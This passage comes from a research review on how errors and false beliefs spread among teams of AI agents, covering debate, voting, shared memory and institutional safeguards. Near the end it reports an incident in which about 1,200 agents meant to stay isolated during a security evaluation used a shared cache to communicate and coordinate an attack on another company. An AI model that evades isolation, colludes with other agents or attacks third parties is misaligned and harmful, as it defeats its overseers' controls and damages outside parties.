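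Xie and colleagues fitted the model to teams with open discussion and found a β of 0.37 and a δ of 0.025. If four agents all read one another and one starts with a false statement, β × ρ is 1.11, far above δ. Each of the other agents has a 37% chance of relying on the statement after one round, 69% after two and 87% after three. Because δ cannot exceed 1, the statement would spread at first even if every agent dropped it after one round.

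The formula fitted the observed spread closely, but it assumes that every message is a separate chance to persuade. Copies of one model probably react alike, so an argument that fails to persuade one may not persuade the others. Xie and colleagues describe their threshold as a rough guide rather than a calibrated prediction.

They then tested six widely used frameworks for building agent teams by placing an outdated notice about a moved data source in the first agent's standing instructions. In five of them, every agent came to rely on the notice, even in some teams with a reviewer or quality-control agent. This test is close to a worst case, because models are trained to follow their standing instructions. When the researchers instead sent a bare false claim as an ordinary message, it almost never reached the final product, except in one framework on one type of task, where it did so 46.7%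 of the time. Claims that appeared to have official backing usually reached it in 85% to 100% of runs.

A note in a team's record probably influences agents more than a stray message would, especially if the prompt describes the record as reviewed, but less than an instruction would.

How far an error spreads also depends on where it starts. In two frameworks where a coordinator passes information between workers, a false statement that started with the coordinator reached all the agents. One that started with a worker reached 9.7% of agents in one framework and 15.9% in the other, because it spread only if the coordinator accepted it. A shared notes file also reaches every agent, but false entries aren't filtered out unless an agent checks each entry before the others read it.

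### Sixteen agents with the same faulty data

Isolated agents can also pick up the same error from a common source. Kim (2026), in *Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery*, gave 16 separate sessions of Claude Opus 5 the same problem. Each agent searched a database of 12,499 metal-organic frameworks, porous crystals that can hold gas, for the one that would store and release the most methane. Simulating the whole database would have taken roughly 22,900 processor-hours, but each agent had only 1,610, with a $280 spending limit and up to a week to work. Kim did not tell the agents about one another.

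Before the agents started, Kim checked the database for faulty entries and planned a separate calculation of the best materials. The agents saw neither.

Their methods varied widely. No two agents took the same first five steps, and the number of structures they reported screening ranged from 106 to 5,006. Some trained small models to predict good candidates, while others ran quick, rough simulations of as many structures as possible. Eight also designed a total of 2,253 new materials.

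The agents still reached similar conclusions. Eleven reported the same copper framework as one of the best, and ten of them calculated values between 198.9 and 200.1 cubic centimetres of methane per cubic centimetre of material. Kim's separate calculation covered 2,344 sound structures, and at least one agent had reported each of the top nine.

But 15 of the 16 agents named a different entry as the best, at about 207, and that entry was faulty. The real crystal has negatively charged ions between its layers. When the database's curators removed the solvent from the published structure, they also removed the ions, which left extra room for methane in the simulations. The sixteenth agent avoided the mistake only because it never examined the entry.

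The 15 values differed by less than the margin of error on a single simulation. Someone who saw only those values would probably have trusted this result more than any other in the study.

At least ten agents noticed something odd about the structure, such as its low density or exposed copper atoms, but took it as the reason for the high capacity. One correctly calculated that the copper atoms carried a charge of +8, then balanced it with negative groups that were not in the file. Within days, three agents had used the faulty entry as a starting point or benchmark for designing new materials, so the error affected later work much as a false note in a shared record would.

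Kim also required eight of the agents, chosen at random, to complete seven checks, including a fresh rerun of their best result. All eight did the rerun, compared with one of the other eight. Seven of the agents with required checks still chose the faulty entry, because a rerun starts from the same file. Checking whether each structure's charges balanced would have been more useful, and the agents' instructions already required balanced charges in any structure they modified.

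Kim distinguishes how varied the agents' methods are, how stable their conclusions are, and whether their data are independent. The 16 agents had varied methods and stable conclusions, but they all used the same database. Someone who asked three of them at random would have had a 98% chance of hearing about the best sound material from at least one, but most of the three would always have favored the faulty one.

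The study covers one model, one database and one problem, so it does not show how often such errors occur. It also does not show whether communication between the agents would have helped. The agent that calculated the charge might have alerted the others, or the others might have accepted its explanation.

Two accidents during the study offer limited evidence of how agents treat outside information. A fault in a shared directory put one agent's files into two other agents' workspaces. One agent received a draft report, and the other found its record of progress overwritten. Both noticed, set the files aside and reported no results based on them. The agent that received the draft later withheld one of its analyses because it could not show that the work was its own.

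The other accident was a false notice about the computing system, which the experiment's operators sent to all the agents and withdrew a day later. By then, four agents had abandoned calculation grids that worked. Excluding those four does not change the main results. Two agents and four agents are too few for firm conclusions, but the contrast fits Xie and colleagues' finding that official-looking claims spread most easily.

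### Taking back a finding that proves wrong

Deleting a false note does not undo what agents have already done with it. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) describes how honest agents that accept a made-up claim can publish articles supporting it, and other agents later find those articles in their searches. It also cites an experiment in which a false report persisted among honest agents after the agent that planted it had left.

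Adding a correction beside the false note seems to help. In the shared-memory benchmark, when the agent saw one true claim and one false claim, its final answer was only the false one in 15% of 160 cases and included both in another 29%. When three or more false claims accompanied the true one, it gave only the false answer in 42% of 24 cases. In all these scenarios, an official document later confirmed the truth, so a teammate's correction might help less.

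The benchmark's software also allowed rules to dispute, downgrade or replace entries, but none of the rules that Li and colleagues tested did so. So none of the 1,695 false claims that entered the memory was corrected. Li and colleagues rightly call correction "untested rather than absent".

To withdraw a finding fully, a team must also identify everything that depends on it. Li and colleagues told agents to name any shared claim they relied on, but the Qwen agents never did. A trace that followed exact wording, citations and these declarations missed 1,524 false statements by Llama agents. With Claude, the trace flagged too many statements, including 839 that cited a false source without endorsing it, compared with 405 that repeated the false claim.

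Better records could make a false note easier to deal with. In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), a system for research agents, each shared finding lists the observed result separately from its proposed explanation. It also includes the conditions tested, the remaining uncertainty and the original source. Other agents can then drop an explanation that fails and keep the observation, and if the observation itself was wrong, they can at least see where it came from.

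The speed of correction also matters. Xie and colleagues measured how many rounds of work had built on an error before someone stepped in. The average was 1.0 rounds for a correction at the second step and 3.9 for one at the sixth. This increase is almost inevitable, since a later correction gives the error more time to spread, so the figures measure how much work needs cleaning up, not whether agents accept the correction.

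Stopping a false claim before teammates read it works better, at least in tests. Xie and colleagues built software that splits each message into separate claims, compares them with confirmed ones, and sends contradicted claims back for rewriting. Depending on the setting, 89% to 94% of final products were free of the planted error, compared with 32% when agents only reviewed their own messages. Without the step that blocks or sends back false claims, the figure fell to 3.1%, about the same as the 2.2% with no protection, so detecting errors barely helped by itself. The software relied on a knowledge base that the researchers had built for the tests, and a new research finding usually has no such reference.

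Almost nobody has measured recovery in systems that keep long-term records. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) surveyed 435 works and found only 27 with any way to roll back a stored entry and its effects. None of the 27 reported how often recovery succeeded or what resources it required. Even software projects, which can easily undo a code change, do not automatically undo the notes that agents wrote because of it.

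In a small test by Ding and colleagues, three memory systems that stored raw text met only 7 of 15 requirements, such as flagging conflicting entries and logging reversals. Two systems that condensed the text into short facts met 3 and 4, because condensing removed details such as how far to trust each source. A program written to follow the rules met all 15, so the requirements are achievable. The test used small models and only nine kinds of fault, so it is better evidence of what such memory systems leave out than of how products compare.

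Ding and colleagues also examined two systems that run long research programmes. DeepScientist accumulates findings over a campaign of about a month and validates promising ones more carefully before they influence which experiments come next. EvoScientist keeps separate records of ideas and experiments, including directions that failed. Both precautions should keep some errors out, but neither system's evaluation measures recovery when a finding passes validation and later proves wrong. To demonstrate recovery, the developers would need to show that withdrawing the finding also changes the later results and plans that depended on it.

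## How can agents talk without losing their independence?

A false belief is hard to withdraw once agents have built on it, so most remedies act earlier, before or during the exchange of views. All of them risk making agents resist correct peers as well as wrong ones. Telling GPT-4o agents to change answers only for a concrete reason blocked useful revisions along with harmful ones.

### Answers first, discussion afterwards

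The simplest remedy is to have every agent answer alone and have software store the answers before discussion starts. Debates in the style of Du and colleagues already begin with independent answers, but in some systems agents speak in turn, so only the first speaker answers without seeing anyone else's view.

In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) tested groups of three copies of Llama 3 8B on StrategyQA, a set of multi-step yes-or-no questions. When the agents spoke in turn, later speakers often just improved the first speaker's answer, and groups scored 58.3% on average. Having every agent write its own draft first raised accuracy by 3.3 points. Accuracy rose by 7.4 points when the agents also stopped exchanging messages and saw only one another's solutions from the previous round.

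That last procedure is close to what Du and colleagues' agents did from the start. The gain therefore shows that taking turns is a poor way to debate. Kaesberg and colleagues did not test whether debate beats a vote over the same number of isolated answers. Variety alone does not explain the gain. Telling agents to be critical made their answers just as varied as the best method did, but raised accuracy by only 1.1 points. When agents shared their reasoning but withheld their final answers, the answers became more alike and accuracy fell by 6.4 points.

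The software can also use the blind answers to decide whether a discussion is needed. In *HCP-MAD* (2026), two agents built on different models answer alone, and the software returns their answer if they agree, so easy questions need only two answers. If they differ, they debate until they agree, swap answers or reach a deadlock. After a swap or deadlock, more agents join for a wider vote.

The risk is that the two agents agree on a wrong answer. Suppose each is wrong on 20% of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, 5.9% of the answers they agree on are wrong. If every agent gets the same 10% of questions wrong, as in the earlier example of shared errors, and errs independently on the rest, the figure is 13.5%. Holding a debate even when the agents agree would probably not help much, since in Hu and colleagues' test with Llama, debate turned unanimous votes from right to wrong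 about as often as from wrong to right.

A checker should also judge the answer without reading the discussion. When Kaesberg and colleagues asked agents whether they wanted to challenge a group's final answer, agents that could read the whole discussion challenged it 10% less often than agents that saw only the answer, and 60% less often on StrategyQA. The challenges did not improve the answers in either case, so a checker probably needs new evidence, such as a test result, as well as a fresh view. That evidence has to arrive early, because in Shu's experiment a test result that counted as one vote could not change any decision after the judges had talked.

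Recording each agent's answer before it sees the others' takes almost no extra effort and leaves agents as open to correction as before. The record lets reviewers see any initial disagreement, though it does not improve the discussion itself.

### Separate groups and fewer connections

Two experiments with people suggest that it also matters who hears whom. In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 people factual questions with numerical answers and let them revise their estimates over five rounds. Between rounds, some participants saw the average of the others' estimates or all of the individual estimates, while a control group saw neither. Among participants who saw this information, estimates moved closer together, but the group became no more accurate. Participants still grew more confident, and the true value tended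 to lie near the edge of the narrower range of estimates.

*Aggregated Knowledge from a Small Number of Debates Outperforms the Wisdom of Large Crowds* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2018) reports that conversation improved a crowd's estimates. A live crowd of 5,180 people answered questions such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, first alone and then in groups of five that talked and agreed on an estimate. The average of the groups' estimates was more accurate than the average of the first answers, and averaging the estimates of only four groups was more accurate than averaging thousands of individual answers.

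Two differences between the experiments could explain the opposite results. Lorenz and colleagues' participants saw numbers without reasons, while Navajas and colleagues' could argue. Navajas and colleagues' groups of five also worked separately, so a mistake accepted by one group did not spread to the others.

The same arrangement for agents would split nine of them into three groups of three, let each group discuss, and take a vote among the groups. If each agent is independently right 70% of the time, as in the earlier examples, a vote among all nine blind answers is right 90.1% of the time. If discussion only makes each group adopt its own majority's answer, each group is right 78.4% of the time and a vote among the three groups is right 88.0% of the time, slightly less often than the blind vote. If discussion raises each group's accuracy to 85%, the vote among groups is right 93.9% of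 the time. The two methods are equally accurate when each group is right about 80.5% of the time, so discussion needs to add only about two points to the accuracy of a majority vote within each group.

Separate groups also limit the damage when discussion is useless. If agents copy random peers until they agree, one group of nine is right 70% of the time, while a vote among three separate groups of three is right 78.4% of the time. The agents also read 18 replies per exchange instead of 72. But separate groups of copies of one model can still make the same mistake, as isolated copies do. Navajas and colleagues' participants probably differed from one another far more than such copies do.

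Software can also reduce the connections within one group. *Group Perspective Matters* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of doing this for six agents, two from each of three small models, over six rounds. The group averaged 58.0% over three sets of questions with a star pattern, which connects the agents through a central one, and 52.7% with a ring, in which agents connect only to their neighbours. A method that prunes repetitive messages used about a quarter fewer tokens and scored 48.0%. These results show that the choice of connections matters, but not whether having fewer is better, because the comparison has no fully connected group. The objection also applies fully to a fixed pattern, since it cuts off correct peers as readily as wrong ones.

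After each round, Wu and colleagues' own method, DEAR, measures how similar the agents' conclusions and reasoning are. A small trained program uses those similarities to select which peers each agent will read next, and a second program sets how random each agent's next reply will be. Both programs learned from a reward for correct final answers, and the language models did not change.

In one example, three agents were asked how many loops there are in a Feynman diagram, a drawing that physicists use to calculate how particles interact. The only clue was an estimate that included the factor 1/(4π)⁶. One agent correctly answered three, and the other two mistook the exponent for the number of loops and answered six. DEAR showed the correct agent nothing from its peers, and showed each of the other two both of its peers' replies. One of the two wrong agents then worked out that each loop contributes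 1/(4π)², so an exponent of six means three loops, and the other corrected itself a round later.

The table shows how often a lone agent among three copies of Qwen3-8B joined the other two, first in ordinary debate and then with DEAR.

| Questions | Right agent joined a wrong majority (%) | Wrong agent joined a right majority (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 43.3 → 12.5 | 65.2 → 84.2 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 51.4 → 18.3 | 73.9 → 82.5 |
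| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 22.5 → 14.2 | 74.5 → 94.5 |
| TruthfulQA | 41.7 → 18.3 | 79.3 → 86.7 |

By these figures, DEAR made agents resist wrong majorities without making them resist correct ones. CortexDebate, an earlier method that chooses connections by the agents' confidence, did not do this on every set. On MATH-500 it reduced harmful switches from 51.4% to 23.3%, but also reduced beneficial ones from 73.9% to 59.6%.

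But neither kind of switch in the table changes the vote, because the other two agents already outnumber the lone one. Accuracy improves when members of a wrong majority switch to the minority's correct answer, as in the Feynman example, and neither rate includes those switches.

DEAR's accuracy is still unusually good for a form of debate. It averaged 72.3% on four sets of mathematics problems, compared with 66.6% for a vote over 16 isolated answers, and 73.7% on four other sets, compared with 66.9%. It also used fewer tokens than the vote. Part of the lead may come from tuning, since DEAR adjusts the randomness of each reply and learned how to do so from questions with known answers. Like Zhu and colleagues' confidence training, it needs labelled examples, which should resemble the real task. With GPT-4o-mini on TruthfulQA, DEAR beat ordinary debate by 11.5 points after training on similar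 questions, but by only 4.0 after training on school mathematics.

### Groups of different models

Mixing models addresses the cause of shared wrong answers, because different models may make different mistakes. In the best-known case for mixing, *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) argue that designers should combine models rather than run debates among copies of one. Ferreira and colleagues write that studies most consistently attribute gains from debate to mixing models.

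Zhang and colleagues tested four debate designs on nine benchmarks, sending each agent's call at random to either GPT-4o-mini or Llama-3.1-70B. *PACE* (2026) re-examines the published averages. The mixed version beat the average of the two single-model versions in all four designs. It beat the better single-model version in three designs and lost to it in one, and this comparison is more relevant because a user would normally choose the better model. The test also did not include a vote over answers produced in isolation or measure computation, so it cannot show that mixed debate is worth the computation it uses.

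Wu and colleagues found a larger effect. In ordinary debate on GPQA Diamond, three copies of Qwen3-8B scored 40.0%, and a team of Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and GLM-4-9B scored 57.3%. Prompting the three Qwen copies to have different personalities added only 0.7 points. On 30 competition problems from AIME, three copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with identical prompts scored 53.3%, while a team of Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 86.7%.

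These comparisons do not include the new members' solo scores. GPT-5.4 may be better at competition mathematics than Claude Sonnet 4.5, so asking it alone might have worked just as well. Mixing also does not require discussion, since voting slightly beat debate in Ferreira and colleagues' mixed teams.

Mixing models does not make agents more resistant to changing their answers, so the objection applies only indirectly. How much agents gain or lose depends on which other agents are in the group. In Nilayam and colleagues' groups, adding a stronger agent helped far more than adding a weaker one. The user also has to run or pay for several models and know which of them are good at the task.

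### Choosing the group's answer

After a discussion, the group needs a rule for turning several views into one answer. Kaesberg and colleagues compared seven rules. Under three, agents talked until more than half, more than two thirds, or all of them agreed. Under the other four, agents talked for three rounds and then voted by picking one answer, ranking the answers, dividing 25 points among them, or approving as many as they liked.

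With Llama 3 8B, consensus beat voting on knowledge tests by 2.8 points on average, which is small compared with the variation between runs. Voting did better on reasoning tests, by 13.2 points on average, but almost all of that gap came from two of the three test sets. On one of those two, a set of murder mysteries, the small model often failed to follow the instructions when it had to reach consensus. With Llama 3 70B, the large gap on that set disappeared, and discussion beat a single agent reasoning step by step in only a few cases.

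The rules also showed how agreeable the agents were. When they could approve several answers, they often approved all of them, and 59% of those discussions ended without a decision. Accuracy on StrategyQA also tended to fall as the agents talked for more rounds before voting.

Another approach follows the majority vote unless the minority seems to have the better case. *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 answer 1,754 questions alone and then debate for two rounds. The agents still split two to one on 686 questions, and the lone agent was right on 175 (25.5%) of these. Always siding with the lone agent would have lowered accuracy by 19 points.

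He and colleagues therefore trained a small statistical model to recognise the cases in which the lone agent is right. It uses 22 measurements from each debate, such as who changed position, who brought new arguments and how highly GPT-4o rated each side's reasoning. The most useful measurements compared how often agents endorsed each side's arguments. If the lone agent's arguments were endorsed nearly as often as the majority's, the majority was less trustworthy.

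The rule overturned 48 majorities, 39 of them correctly, which raised accuracy from 74.3% to 76.0%. It overturned only 9 of 511 correct majorities, but it adopted a lone agent's answer in only 22% of the cases where that agent was right. It is a cautious answer to the objection, because it gives up most of the possible benefit to avoid overturning correct majorities.

The gain is also probably smaller than it looks. For each of the six question sets, He and colleagues chose the certainty threshold for overturning a vote that gave the largest gain on those same questions. A strict enough threshold overturns almost no votes and so can hardly do worse than the vote, which makes a gain on all six sets unsurprising. The best single threshold for all the sets gave a gain of 1.1 points. The rule also needs labelled debates for training, and it needs agents to still disagree after the discussion,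 when many groups no longer do.

### When to hand the question to a person

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, measured how often agents that disagree at first come to agree on a wrong answer. Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B each answered 4,158 questions from eight MMLU-Pro subjects alone, then exchanged views three times. They disagreed at first on 1,963 questions, and 469 of these (23.9%) ended in a unanimous wrong answer. The rate was 34.8% in law and 12.1% in mathematics. Including questions on which the agents had agreed from the start, 586 debates (14.1%) ended in a unanimous wrong answer. By these counts, the agents still disagreed on only 138 questions at the end, so a rule like He and colleagues' would have had few questions to act on.

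In the same counts, agreement among the blind answers was a better sign of a correct result than unanimity after debate. Of the 2,195 questions on which the agents agreed from the start, about 5% ended in wrong consensus, while 14.6% of all unanimous answers after debate were wrong.

Wang and colleagues add a rule for deciding when the system may act on the debate's result, rather than trying to improve the debate itself. The rule uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that produces a set of candidate answers instead of one. Each agent states a probability for every option, and software averages them. On half of the questions, whose answers are known, the software subtracts the correct option's average probability from 1 and finds the value *q* that about 95% of these differences do not exceed. For a new question, it keeps every option whose average probability is at least 1 − *q*.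 If exactly one option remains, the system acts on it. Otherwise, a person decides.

If new questions resemble the known ones, the set will include the right answer at least 95% of the time on average. When only one option remains, it may be right less often than that. The guarantee also covers a fixed round of debate, not a system that stops as soon as one option remains.

After the last exchange, the rule held back 81.9% of the wrong consensuses and 31.9% of the correct ones. The table compares it with a simpler rule from the same study, which depends only on whether the top option's average probability reaches 95%. We calculated the last row from the published counts, for a rule that sends a question to a person whenever the blind answers differed.

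| Rule | Wrong consensuses held back (%) | Correct consensuses held back (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal set has several options | 81.9 | 31.9 |
| Top option's average probability is below 95% | 79.4 | 26.8 |
| Blind answers differed | 80.0 | 39 to 44 |

The blind answers are worth storing because checking them alone catches about as many wrong consensuses as the conformal method. This check doesn't need known answers or stated probabilities, but it leads to more unnecessary reviews.

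Results also varied widely by subject. In mathematics, an option needed an average probability of 26% to stay in the set, and the method held back only 11.4% of wrong consensuses. In law, an option needed only 0.3%, and the sets contained almost seven of the ten options on average. The method held back 97.5% of wrong consensuses in law but also 95.9% of correct ones, so it was mostly declining to answer rather than distinguishing correct verdicts from wrong ones.

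The method acts only after the agents have finished, so it cannot make them resist a correct peer. Its drawback instead is that it sends some correct answers for review. Each question also takes 12 model calls, because every agent answers four times.

### Proposals for institutions of research agents

Research agents rarely choose from ten options, so these methods do not apply directly to their work. Two groups of researchers have proposed rules that protect independence in similar ways across whole communities of agents, but neither group has tested whether the rules make research more reliable.

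Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, suggests that reviewers record their assessments before they see one another's. He also suggests that institutions choose reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families, and record which model did what so that people can trace shared errors. Published findings would stay open to revision, and each correction would link to the later work that relied on the finding. Törnberg has built some of these rules into MoltJournal, a journal for research agents that he designed and runs, so he is not a neutral judge of them.

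Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone (2026), in *A Society of Researchers*, describe a running system with about ten thousand agents. A few hundred lead investigators propose projects and compete for computing time. Three judge agents score each proposal separately, one for its method, one for its value and one for its boldness. Agents that check earlier results never exchange messages with the agents whose work they check. Investigators present their results at periodic conferences instead of posting them immediately, so that different approaches have time to develop.

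In an early round, one group reported that growing a language model from a smaller trained one used less computing time than training it from scratch. A group that had not taken part rebuilt the whole training process and found an advantage more than twice as large. Several groups then tested the claim without communicating, and the system recorded that they did not all agree. With a shared notes file, the groups might have settled on the first result. But the system has only three judge roles, which Asaria and colleagues regard as a minimum, and keeping agents apart does not remove the errors they share. Nobody outside the project has reviewed its papers.

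Rules like these also need enforcement. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation during an OpenAI security evaluation used a shared software cache to exchange messages and coordinate an attack on another company, Hugging Face. Blocking communication between reviewers is therefore a stronger safeguard than telling them not to confer.

Asaria and colleagues have not yet compared their society with unorganised agents, or with agents under a central planner, using the same computing time. Törnberg proposes a similar experiment, in which matched groups of agents do the same research under different rules. One group would record independent assessments and another would deliberate together. Testing the groups on manuscripts with known errors would show which group catches more.
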